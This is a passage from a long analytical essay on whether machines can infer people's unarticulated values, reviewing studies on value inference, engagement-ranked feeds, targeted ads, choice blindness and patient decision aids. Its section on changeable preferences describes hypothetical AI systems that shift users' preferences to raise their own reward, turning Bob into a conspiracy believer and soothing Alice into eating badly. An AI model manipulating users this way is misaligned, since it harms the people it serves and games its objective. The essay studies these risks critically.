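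| Method | Correct on all questions | Correct on contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Value network, with the person's numbers | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| Value network, with no information about the person | 72.7% | 58.7% |
| Steered language model, with the person's numbers | 64.9% | 55.5% |
| Steered language model, with average numbers | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Unsteered language model, with the person's answers in its prompt | 62.3% | 55.2% |

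Steering the language model with the person's own numbers instead of average ones made it only 1.6 points more accurate. The steered model beat the much simpler method of putting the person's answers in the prompt by 2.6 points overall, but the two were almost equally accurate on contested questions. Respondents gave the most common answer about 73% of the time, so always guessing that answer would have beaten the steered model by eight points.

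The value network did better by itself. On contested questions, the person's numbers raised its accuracy by more than 12 points. The 32 numbers evidently contain information about individuals, but much of it doesn't reach the language model's answers.

Xu and colleagues report that the system can stop after about eight of 131 possible questions and keep 94% of the benefit of asking them all. A standard adaptive questionnaire kept at most 42%. The system saves an impressive number of questions, but asking all 131 seems to improve accuracy by only about three percentage points.

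The advantage over prompting was similarly small in a survey of 858 Americans. The system used their answers about whether the world is, for example, safe or dangerous to predict their opinions on medicine, science and risk. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.9% for prompting with the same answers. The gap was much wider, at 61.4% to 51.9%, for simulated people choosing food, but their choices depended only on how spicy and how vegetarian the food was.

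Steering also affected what the language model wrote. When asked about the government's role in providing retirement income, it answered on behalf of one respondent that the government should not be involved, which matched his minority view. The researchers chose this example from cases where steering had worked. Among people with minority views, using their own profile moved the text to their side 8.1% of the time and away from it 5.7% of the time.

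### When a discovery counts as a mistake

Both studies score the machine against what people report about themselves. This is a reasonable way to test whether a machine could replace a questionnaire, but it can't directly show that the machine found a value the person had never articulated. When the machine's answer matches the person's, the questionnaire could already have brought it out, and any other answer is scored as an error, even when the person's own answer is wrong.

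Suppose the grandfather rates the importance of treating every child the same as 6 out of 6 on a questionnaire. A machine given his descriptions of a dozen quarrels might predict a 2, because he keeps siding with whichever child has had the worse day. Scoring the machine against his questionnaire answer would penalize it for the most useful thing it had learned about him.

In the study with Day, about 36% of the model's answers, or roughly 21 of the 57 per person, were at least two points away from the participant's. Most of these were probably ordinary errors, like the one involving the kebab, but a few are harder to dismiss as mistakes. One woman gave caring for nature a 5, and the model gave it a 2. She found the lower score fair in a way, because she cared a lot about nature but wasn't doing much for it.

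The best candidate for a value the model discovered comes from a PhD student who said he had been "self-counseling" about his decision to do a PhD. He thought his chats had revealed that deep down he wanted to be rich, and that the model sometimes captured his real position better than his own answers did. But he also accepted the model's low score for national security after reading its explanation. His agreement is weak evidence in both cases, because it is hard to tell whether he was recognizing something about himself or being persuaded.

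Invented users avoid the problem of unreliable self-reports but create another. In *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 3,000 scenarios to teach models about users' unstated preferences. In their example, a user is uncomfortable sharing her real-time location and wants another way to keep her family updated. A service that sends them a pin whenever she arrives somewhere would fit her request but also build up a log of her movements. Li and colleagues suggest that she really wants autonomy and control over what other people know about her.

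This is a sensible guess, but there is no real woman who could confirm it. A language model also wrote the critiques and scores that the researchers used for training, so a trained model may mostly be learning to match another model's judgments about what such a person would want. Training raised one accuracy score on these scenarios from 23.0% to 84.7%. When people rated conversations from a different dataset, the trained model averaged 3.92 out of 5, only slightly higher than the 3.72 for a model prompted to reason step by step.

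### Better tests

Researchers can ask a person whether she endorses an inferred value, but a single yes isn't enough to confirm it. People may agree because an explanation is well written, or because a description would suit anyone, as the middling ratings for the random answers suggest. Researchers could show each person two equally fluent descriptions, one based on her own chats and the other on a stranger's, and ask which fits her. They could ask again a few weeks later, when she no longer remembers the wording. If she kept choosing her own, fluency would be unlikely to explain her choice.

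Even a person's later endorsement of a value can mislead if the value wasn't fully formed to begin with. If the woman who felt uneasy after calls with her sister adopted a chatbot's word for the feeling, "guilt", she might sincerely say a year later that she had felt guilty all along.

Researchers can also check whether an inferred value is stable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends testing whether inferred patterns hold up under resampling, that is, when they are inferred again from a different selection of the data. With Day, researchers could divide each person's chats in half and have the model fill in the questionnaire from each half separately. If it scored tradition at 2 from one half and 5 from the other, neither score would mean much. But a model that underestimates everyone's attachment to tradition would do so with both halves, so a stable score can still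 be wrong. A score that changes over several years may also reflect a real change in the person's values.

The most informative test would be to predict new choices when the model and the person disagree about what that person values. Suppose the model rates wealth as very important to the PhD student, but he says it hardly matters. Researchers could record both ratings, then see whether he takes a research post or a better-paid job at a bank. One decision wouldn't settle much, because he might have debts or a sick parent. But hundreds of such disagreements could show whether the model's ratings or people's own better predicted their choices. If the model's did, it would have learned something that people couldn't or wouldn't report.

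Neither study tried this. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their system on survey answers and opinions rather than behaviour, and that people's stated values are only modestly linked to how they behave.

Even if the machine passed this test, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that a component inferred from people's choices may predict those choices well without corresponding to any stable value. For example, the main direction in which VISTA steers the language model combines religious belief, traditional morality and opposition to immigration. Xu and colleagues call it religious traditionalism, and the name has some support, since a respondent's position along this direction correlated at 0.49 with a score for valuing loyalty, authority and purity from a separate questionnaire that the system was never given.

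But an atheist might oppose immigration because he thinks it lowers his wages. The system might place him partway towards religious traditionalism and predict several of his answers correctly, although he doesn't hold that value. The component reflects which answers tend to go together across thousands of people, and his reasons may differ from theirs.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends checking such names with people and testing whether a component predicts anything that simple facts about a person, or a few of her earlier answers, would not. The value network in VISTA clearly beats a version with no information about the person, but also beating a version that had only her age and how often she goes to church would be more impressive.

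The strongest evidence would combine prediction with endorsement. If a machine's account of the grandfather predicted how he settled new quarrels better than "taking turns" did, and he rejected a decoy but still recognized himself in the machine's account weeks later, it would be reasonable to say the machine had learned a value he had never articulated. If the account predicted his decisions but he rejected it, he might be in denial, or the machine might have found a habit he disapproves of, and more predictions wouldn't show which.

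### What developers ask of their models

Developers already want models to act on what people leave unsaid. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and that they should do this while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

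Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection of the Spec, "consider context carefully", covers how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. Day's conversations provided this kind of evidence. Under the revised Spec, models should also be truthful about their uncertainty and strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. Together, these principles seem to favour a model that forms a view about an unstated want, presents it as a guess, and lets the person correct it.

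According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), current models don't yet fully meet the revised Spec, and OpenAI is exploring new ways to train them. The report compares the approach to that of Anthropic, which guides its models with a written set of principles it calls a constitution.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

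Unstated wants are often hard to infer. Suppose a man who says his family comes first but works seventy hours a week asks an assistant to plan his month. In his messages, he is enthusiastic about a project at work and regrets missing his daughter's football matches. The assistant could reasonably infer that he wants more time for either one, so it would do better to ask him before scheduling his Saturdays.

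## When a machine assigns a value to a person

If the assistant fills the man's Saturdays with work without asking him, it has assigned him a value, because it has acted on a guess about what matters to him without showing him the guess or getting his agreement. The guess may be right, and he might have said, if asked, that the project comes first this month, but the assistant would still have decided for him.

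Assigning a value to a person is different from persuading him to adopt it. An assistant that argues that a user should put a project first is trying to change what he values, and he can answer the argument. An assistant that blocks out his Saturdays for the project is acting as though it already knew that he puts the project first.

This assistant can at least draw on his messages. It has no information about a new user but still has to fill the calendar, so it uses a default, a value it assigns to everyone it knows nothing about. A default is harder to object to than an inference because there is no profile to look up and the user may not realize there was a choice to make.

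### Defaults in everyday tasks

Someone who asks an assistant to order a fruit basket rarely says how much more they would pay to support a local farmer. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues gave 30 such tasks to 100 American adults and six language models. Each model did every task 100 times. The tasks included choosing a flight, dividing a maths class into study groups and working out a restaurant bill with a tip.

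About three-quarters of the people bought the basket at a farmers' market for 11% more than the chain store charged, while most of the models rarely did. People and Gemini tipped nearly 20% on average. GPT-3.5 regularly tipped less than 10%, which gives the waiter about $6 less on a $60 meal. People often spread the strongest students across the study groups, as GPT-4o did, but the other five models grouped students by ability. All six models differed significantly from the people on 21 of the 30 tasks. The models also differed from one another on 27 tasks, so the values a user gets by default depend partly on which company's assistant she uses.

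Supporting the farmer cost the survey respondents nothing, so real shoppers may be stingier. The researchers tested the models in August and September 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

Newer models may match people better overall, but that wouldn't give each user what she wants. Suppose an assistant copied the human split exactly and chose the farmers' market three times in four, at random. On average, it would match a user's wishes (0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.25) = 62.5% of the time. Always choosing the market would raise that to 75%, but it would assign the majority's fondness for local farmers to the quarter of users who would rather save the money. To do better, the assistant has to ask or learn something about the user.

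### What people reply to and what they want

The companies that run social media feeds have plenty of data about each user but have difficulty interpreting it. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. Strictly speaking, a ranking like this assigns a user preferences about individual posts, not values. But if it puts arguments at the top of her feed every day, the effect is much the same as if it had recorded that she values arguing.

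*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people want what such a ranking gives them. The researchers had 806 Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for them. They also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw the two sets shuffled together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

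Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices only very slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological set. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. For most tweets, ranking by engagement matched what people wanted about as well as showing the newest tweets did, but for political tweets it did worse.

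A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), directly compared people's feeds with their values. It covered 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and used Schwartz's 19 values. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to reflect the values they professed, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to go against those values.

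Replies seem to be the main reason. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to things they objected to. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from likes. Someone who cares about nature might like forty photographs of birds, write one angry reply to a man who wants to drain a marsh, and then see many more of his posts. The researchers say in an article reposted by Fast Company Middle East as *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* that protecting nature was among the values X was most likely to demote, and upholding tradition among those it was most likely to amplify.

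The study was observational, and X may have changed since. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged to critics that people who replied angrily to posts had been shown more posts like those. He said that the company had since given much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this had cut such content by an order of magnitude.

Ranking by engagement assumes that people engage with what they want to see, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. The assumption holds for birds but not for the man with the marsh.

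Using people's stated preferences instead also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by what that person said they wanted, the tweets became less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Some readers might, on reflection, want to hear from their opponents, but they can't express that by answering yes or no about each tweet. With a larger pool of tweets, they might also have found opponents they didn't mind hearing from.

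### Adverts as labels

People rarely see what a feed has inferred about them, but online adverts sometimes reveal it. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, studied what happens when people notice. In one experiment, 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then all saw the same advert for an invented restaurant, Eatery 21, which promised "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advert matched their browsing, told others that it matched their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation.

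Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) reports that students in the browsing group were more likely than the others to say the advert implied they had sophisticated tastes in food, and to want a discount coupon for the restaurant. Being the right age and gender for the advert had no such effect. In another experiment, people who believed they were shown an advert for a green product because of their browsing came to see themselves as greener and were more willing to give money to an environmental cause.

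No one had inferred anything about the students' taste in restaurants. It was enough for them to believe that someone had.

Adverts for outdoor products did not change the self-image of people with no interest in the outdoors. A label therefore seems to need some basis in a person's life, such as an occasional hike. This makes it hard to say what the result shows about unarticulated values. A student who comes to think of himself as a person of refined tastes may have noticed something true about himself, or he may have talked himself into it, like the woman who settled on "guilt" as the name for her unease.

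The evidence for the effect is also limited. FORRT's *Journal of Consumer Research*, a public record of attempts to replicate studies from the journal that published this one, lists 38 studies, but not this one. Of those 38, 24 failed to replicate. That may overstate the journal's problems, since researchers tend to pick findings they doubt, but it is a reason for caution about any single result from it.

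In *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, Petro (2020) ran a follow-up with 120 students. Most saw an advert for fitness classes with either a flattering or an unflattering caption, and Petro told some of them that an algorithm had picked it from their Instagram data. The flattering version had no effect. Among students who saw the unflattering one, those told it was personalized rated their own appearance at 2.01 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.62 for those who weren't. It is unclear whether being labelled by an algorithm caused this difference, because neither group differed significantly from students who saw no advert, who averaged 2.35, and the story about Instagram data didn't make students see the unflattering advert as more personalized.

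Language models can now write a full description of a person rather than just a label. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) collects reactions from people who had asked ChatGPT to describe them. It quotes a blogger who found that his portrait "sounded like me without being about me". On a forum, one user joked that the description he got would fit basically everyone on Reddit, while another felt that the model knew her better than her boss did. These reactions are anecdotes, but an experiment could give half the participants a stranger's portrait and test whether they came to resemble it.

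### Three rounds with a grocery app

If a label changes the person, her later behaviour will fit the label better, and the system that applied it will seem to have been right.

Suppose a woman buys the eco-friendly version of a product 40% of the time. Her grocery app puts the figure at 80%, because she has been shopping for a neighbour who buys green soap. It greets her as someone who cares about the planet. She rather likes this, and by each new round she has moved halfway from where she was towards what the app expects:

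| Round | App's estimate | What she does | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 3 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

The app's error has fallen by three-quarters, although its estimate never changed. All of the improvement came from her.

Suppose a different app had started with an estimate of 20% and greeted her as a smart saver. By the same rule, she would have gone from 40% to 30% to 25%, and that app's error would have fallen from 20 points to 5. Opposite predictions about the same woman would both have become more accurate. Real apps also revise their estimates, so the app and the customer would probably meet somewhere in between, which makes it even harder to tell which one changed.

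A company could find out by hiding the greeting from a random group of customers. If similar shoppers who never saw it stayed at 40%, the app didn't discover that she was green.

A system can also produce evidence for its own conclusions without changing anyone. Suppose the woman who cares about nature replies to one in 20 posts that enrage her. If X shows her 20 of these posts a week, she writes one reply, and if it shows her 60, she writes three. She is no angrier than before, but if a system measured her interest by counting replies, that measure would triple.

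The halfway rule is invented, and real labels may have a much smaller effect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which people's views shape what they select and what they select shapes their views, but says this doesn't always escalate. Milli and colleagues mention experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how they felt about the other political party.

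Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, suggest that a chatbot's small influence on people's values can fade quickly. They had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas and fill in a version of Schwartz's questionnaire after each. For the second dilemma, some participants first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers told the models not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. Even so, participants who had chatted gave more weight than the readers to personal interests, mainly achievement and power, relative to their ties with others. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. It had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which everyone faced without a chatbot.

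One conversation probably doesn't change anyone's values for long, but a person who talks to an assistant every day may not have time to return to their earlier values between conversations. Questionnaire answers collected right after a chat also partly reflect the chat, so they are a poor check on what a chatbot has inferred.

### Which version of Bob?

A system can gain from changing a person without holding any view about him. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen by accident. Russell co-wrote the paper, which complicates his first principle, that a machine should satisfy people's preferences. If the machine can change those preferences, it needs a way to determine which ones to satisfy.

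In standard models, a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs, moods and preferences. The machine's actions can change that state, so the same action may be bad by the person's old standards and good by the new ones.

Their example is a man named Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At present he wants it never to do so, and the first round is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a believer, and from then on each round is worth +100. Assume that doing nothing is worth 0. Over three rounds:

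- Scored by how Bob feels at the time: −100 + 100 + 100 = +100
- Scored by what he wanted at the start: −100 − 100 − 100 = −300

A machine that maximizes the first total will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that something close to this happens when engineers train recommender systems to maximize engagement over time, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time she clicks. This can happen without any of the engineers intending it.

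The second total protects Bob as he is now. But if he had already believed the theories when the machine learned his preferences, the same rule would have it keep showing them to him forever. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Another of their examples is a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient named Charlie approves of while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would go on encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

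Relying on the person's final view doesn't work either. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it nags her. She ends up eating badly, feeling fine about it and sincerely grateful to the assistant, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

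Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a machine when preferences can change. Each either rewards some influence that people wouldn't want, or is so cautious that in many situations the machine may do nothing. They also point out that we can't tell from the numbers which influence is bad. The sums would be the same if the conspiracy theories were replaced with cold-water swimming, which Bob dreads now and would love after a week, though many people would be glad of that push.

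Later work tries to limit influence without first deciding which preferences are right. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring how far a person's preferences have moved from a baseline, and capping both the size and the speed of that change. In the grocery app example, the baseline would be the 40% the woman would have kept buying anyway. She is 20 points away from it in round two and 30 in round three, so a cap of ten points per round would have prevented her first jump.

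This is a sensible brake, but it treats all changes in what people value alike, slowing a customer who is coming to care about the planet for good reasons as much as one who is living up to a greeting. The app would also have to know her baseline, which nobody can observe once she has seen the greeting. Comparing her with customers who never saw it gives only an estimate.

### Families, schools and advertisers

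People have always given one another values. A father tells his six-year-old daughter that she is the responsible one and leaves her in charge of her brother, and by sixteen she is very responsible. He never asked her to endorse the description, and it became true because he gave it to her, much as the app's greeting did for its user. Schools tell children that they are kind, or good at sharing, partly in the hope that they will become so. Advertisers have spent a century telling people what sort of person buys a certain car. If all this is acceptable, it is hard to see what is wrong with a machine doing it, especially when the result is a donation to an environmental charity.

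The usual reply is that people need to be able to see an attribution, contest it and have it corrected. The daughter heard what her father said. At fourteen she could shout that she was sick of being responsible, and he might have hired a babysitter. The woman on X can shout at the man with the marsh, but she can't see that the system has classed her anger as interest, and she has no one she can ask to correct it.

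AI can also make advertising harder to contest. People can recognise a car advert as an advert, but *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes assistants whose answers are accurate and balanced but still steer people towards a sponsor's products or gradually change their preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this gradual change *preference laundering*, because the company's aims end up looking like the customer's own wishes.

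The reply is right that the father and the feed differ. It is a weaker guide to what would make assigning a value to someone acceptable, because each of the three protections can fail.

An attribution can influence people because they know it was made about them. The restaurant advert changed how students saw themselves only when they believed it reflected their browsing. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, the same researchers suggest that the small blue icon marking targeted adverts may cause much of the effect, although the industry introduced it to reassure people.

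People also don't always contest a machine's inferences about them, even when they can see them. Petro describes a study by Eslami and colleagues in which people looked through the interests an advertising system had listed for them. When they found a wrong one, many looked for reasons it might be right. The man who wanted to live in a secure country did something similar when he read Day's explanation of his low score.

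Correction works better, at least for people who make the effort. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built controls that let people set how much weight their feed gives to each value. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could use these controls to get feeds that reflected the values they wanted. But Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a commentary by researchers including two from the same team, notes that very few users change a default, which leaves everyone else with the company's choice.

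Families often fail this test too. A mother who decides early on that her son isn't the academic type may never tell him, and he may find out only from the schools she didn't visit. It's fair to criticize her for that, but it doesn't excuse the feed. The boy at least has teachers and friends who may see him differently, whereas millions of people can get the same default from the same model.

Timing is a more serious difficulty, because a person can correct a value assigned to her only while she still disagrees with it. By the third round, the grocery app's customer buys green products 70% of the time, and if the app asked whether she cares about the planet, she would sincerely say yes. Alice would likewise tell her assistant that it was doing a wonderful job. To get a useful answer from the customer, the app would have to ask in the first round, before it greeted her as any particular kind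 of shopper, and the most useful question would be whether the soap was for her.

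## How well people can put their own values into words

Asking the grocery app's customer what she cares about before the app greets her helps only if she can give a good answer, and not everybody can. The grandfather told his daughter that he went by "taking turns", but that isn't what he does. People's statements about themselves are the main alternative to a machine's inferences, so they should face the same tests, including whether they predict people's later choices and whether people still agree with them over time.

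### Explaining one's own choices

Researchers running a sham consumer survey in a shopping mall asked passers-by to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. According to the blog article *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings.

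Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. A woman asked for her mother's maiden name can answer at once, but she can't say how she remembered it. If you ask why she took her job, she will explain fluently, but Nisbett and Wilson think her explanation comes from a theory about why people take jobs rather than from any observation of her own reasons. Such theories are often right, but they fail when the real cause is something people wouldn't think of, such as an item's position on a table.

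Some of the evidence is about fears and opinions. In one experiment, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides of them while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but thought they were noise. When asked, however, they did not report being less afraid of snakes. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who felt they had written freely moved towards the view in their essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. A control group recalled its earlier opinions without difficulty.

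The stocking study concerns the causes of a choice, which aren't the same as values. A shopper who is wrong that she chose a pair for its knit may still be right that she cares about good workmanship. The essay experiment is more worrying because it suggests that a person's claim to have always held a view is poor evidence that they have.

### Jams and posters

Wilson went on to test whether giving reasons can change the preference itself. In the first study in *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared how 49 students and a set of experts rated brands of strawberry jam. Students who had analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than students who hadn't, though a preference can differ from the experts' without being mistaken. In the second study, with 243 students, those who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose the courses that did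 well in student evaluations.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, made each person the judge of her own choice. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat perched on a rope above the words "Gimme a Break". About half the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then picked a poster to take home, with nobody watching.

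Of the 21 women who hadn't given reasons, 20 took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About 25 days later, an experimenter phoned to ask whether they had hung the poster up, whether they would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied, although on the day they chose, they had liked their posters at least as much as the other women liked theirs.

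Wilson and colleagues think it is easier to say something positive about a poster of a cat on a rope than about one of water lilies. On average, the women wrote down 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. Their ratings then correlated with their reasons at 0.93 on average. After a few weeks at home, presumably the reasons had faded and the women looked at posters in their usual way again.

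The effect seemed to be strongest among women who had taken few art courses, and it probably doesn't extend to everything people choose. The researchers expect people to explain fairly well why they like a can opener, because its good qualities are few and easy to name. They also cite evidence that concentrating on a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt people's attitudes in this way.

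Both studies are about tastes, and direct replications of them are hard to find. The poster study is also small, with only eight women in the reasons group choosing a humorous poster. If the explanation is right, it could apply to values too. A man can easily defend the hours he spends working toward a promotion, but he will find it much harder to say what he gets from sitting in near silence with his father on Sunday afternoons. If he has to list his reasons, he may rank those afternoons lower than he does in practice.

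### Defending an answer one never gave

People sometimes even give reasons for a choice they didn't make, an effect psychologists call *choice blindness*. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on this effect, in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces 15 times. In three of those rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photo they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

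In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested something closer to values than a preference for one face over another, which is a taste and perhaps a very slight one. Participants filled in a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, and the researchers then used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. At least one reversal went unnoticed by 69% of participants, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before. A moral opinion on a survey isn't quite a value, since a person can tick "agree" without ever having used the principle to judge anything, but this experiment comes closer to testing values than any other discussed here.

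How often people miss a change depends a good deal on the set-up. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 participants detected 40.5% of the changes, rising from 35% on the first change to 47% on the third. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed unreliable. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants' pupils widened on the manipulated rounds whether or not they reported the change. The researchers conclude that people do detect the swap at some level but hesitate to mention it.

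This partly supports the idea that people know themselves, but it is a problem for interviewing them about their values. If people keep quiet about a wrong photograph because the experimenter seems to know what he is doing, they may also keep quiet when a fluent chatbot gets their values slightly wrong.

### Where people do know

More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies in which people chose between options with several features, as they would when renting a home, and then reported how they had decided. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices and compared the models with the reports. Accuracy varied a lot from person to person, but many participants described their decisions very accurately, and they did better than a sample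 of decision scientists had predicted.

These results can fit with the older ones, because people choosing a flat know that the rent might matter, but hardly anyone suspects that being at the right-hand end of a table might. *People confabulate with high confidence* offers a different explanation, that people make up reasons when their decision rested on weak internal evidence. A participant who barely preferred one face has little evidence to contradict the card trick. On this account, it should be very hard to convince the woman who never lets a guest walk home alone that she had said the opposite, and fairly easy to do the same with the expectant couple.

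The study by Morris and colleagues is closer to being about values than the stocking study is, because the weight a person gives to a short commute or a spare room for her mother is some evidence of what she cares about. They don't test whether she could describe what she cares about in general terms, without reference to a particular set of flats.

### Exercises for patients

Doctors often need patients to say what matters to them, because the best treatment for one person may be wrong for another. Many decision aids, the booklets and websites that prepare patients for a choice, therefore include an exercise to help patients work this out. In one type, patients divide a fixed number of points among the features of a treatment. In another, they say how many years of life they would give up to avoid living in a certain state of health. In a third, they see several characters making the decision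 and pick the one they identify with.

Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed randomized trials of 43 exercises meant to help people clarify their values, and found small improvements. In the 11 trials that counted how many people chose against the values they had stated, the exercises reduced that number by 4 people in every 100. In 14 trials, they reduced *decisional conflict* by 0.2 standard deviations. Decisional conflict covers feeling uncertain, uninformed or unclear about one's values when making a decision.

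The exercises that did most to match people's choices to their stated values are a type of *multicriteria decision analysis*. The patient rates how much each feature of a treatment matters, and the program calculates how well each treatment fits those ratings. Suppose a woman with a bad knee rates pain relief at 9 out of 10 and a quick recovery at 4. Surgery offers 90% of the possible pain relief but scores 20% for recovery, while tablets score 50% for pain relief and 100% for recovery.

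- Surgery: (9 × 0.9) + (4 × 0.2) = 8.9
- Tablets: (9 × 0.5) + (4 × 1.0) = 8.5

The program shows her that surgery fits slightly better. If she had rated recovery one point differently, at 5, surgery would have scored 9.1 and tablets 9.5, so tablets would have come out ahead. People's ratings are not steady enough to rely on a one-point difference. In trials that compared exercises directly, different exercises produced different patterns in what patients rated as important, as one would expect if patients partly construct their priorities while answering.

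The main result is also somewhat circular, because if a program tells people which treatment matches their ratings, more of them will choose that treatment. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Such a result shows that people acted on their ratings, but the ratings could have misstated their values.

Regret is a better test because it doesn't depend on the ratings, but trial results were mixed. Some exercises reduced regret among men with early prostate cancer, while others made no difference to women deciding about prenatal tests or treatment for abnormal bleeding. In one trial, regret fell only after a year. The review has other weaknesses, since hypothetical decisions by fairly similar groups of people heavily influenced its main findings.

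In a later trial, *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (2024), Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues tested an exercise that adapts its questions to patients' earlier answers. It brought patients' choices closer to their stated values, but it didn't make them feel clearer about their values or less conflicted.

Exercises that make people spell out what matters to them seem to help patients a little, even though spelling out reasons made the women in the poster study less happy. The most likely explanation is that most patients care about things that are easy to name, such as pain, recovery time and the risk of side effects. An exercise built on a fixed list of features would do less for a patient whose main worry isn't on the list, such as how her husband, who has never cooked a meal, will manage while she recovers.

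### From a story to a card

To find out what someone else values, people often ask for a story. One participant in *AI and My Values* would have asked a possible friend about their best and worst life choices. Another wanted to know how much the person valued family, friends and health, and what they did about each.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built an interview on the same idea. They wanted values that could guide a chatbot, and words like "honesty" are too vague for that. One person who values honesty pays attention to how her words could mislead, another to how strong her evidence is, and a third to whether she feels at ease with what she is saying. They therefore define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, leaving out whatever is only a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with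 an old friend looks for a place that is open and where they can talk closely, but only the close conversation is something she cherishes. The definition draws on Taylor's account of strong evaluation.

The interview, which GPT-4 conducted, goes like this:

1. The participant picks one of three difficult questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. One is from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one is from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and one asks what weapons the rioters of January 6th used. The participant says what a good reply should take into account.
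2. The chatbot looks behind this first answer. If it is a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule is there to protect.
3. It can ask for a time when the participant lived by that value, or, if nothing comes to mind, about somebody they admire for doing so.
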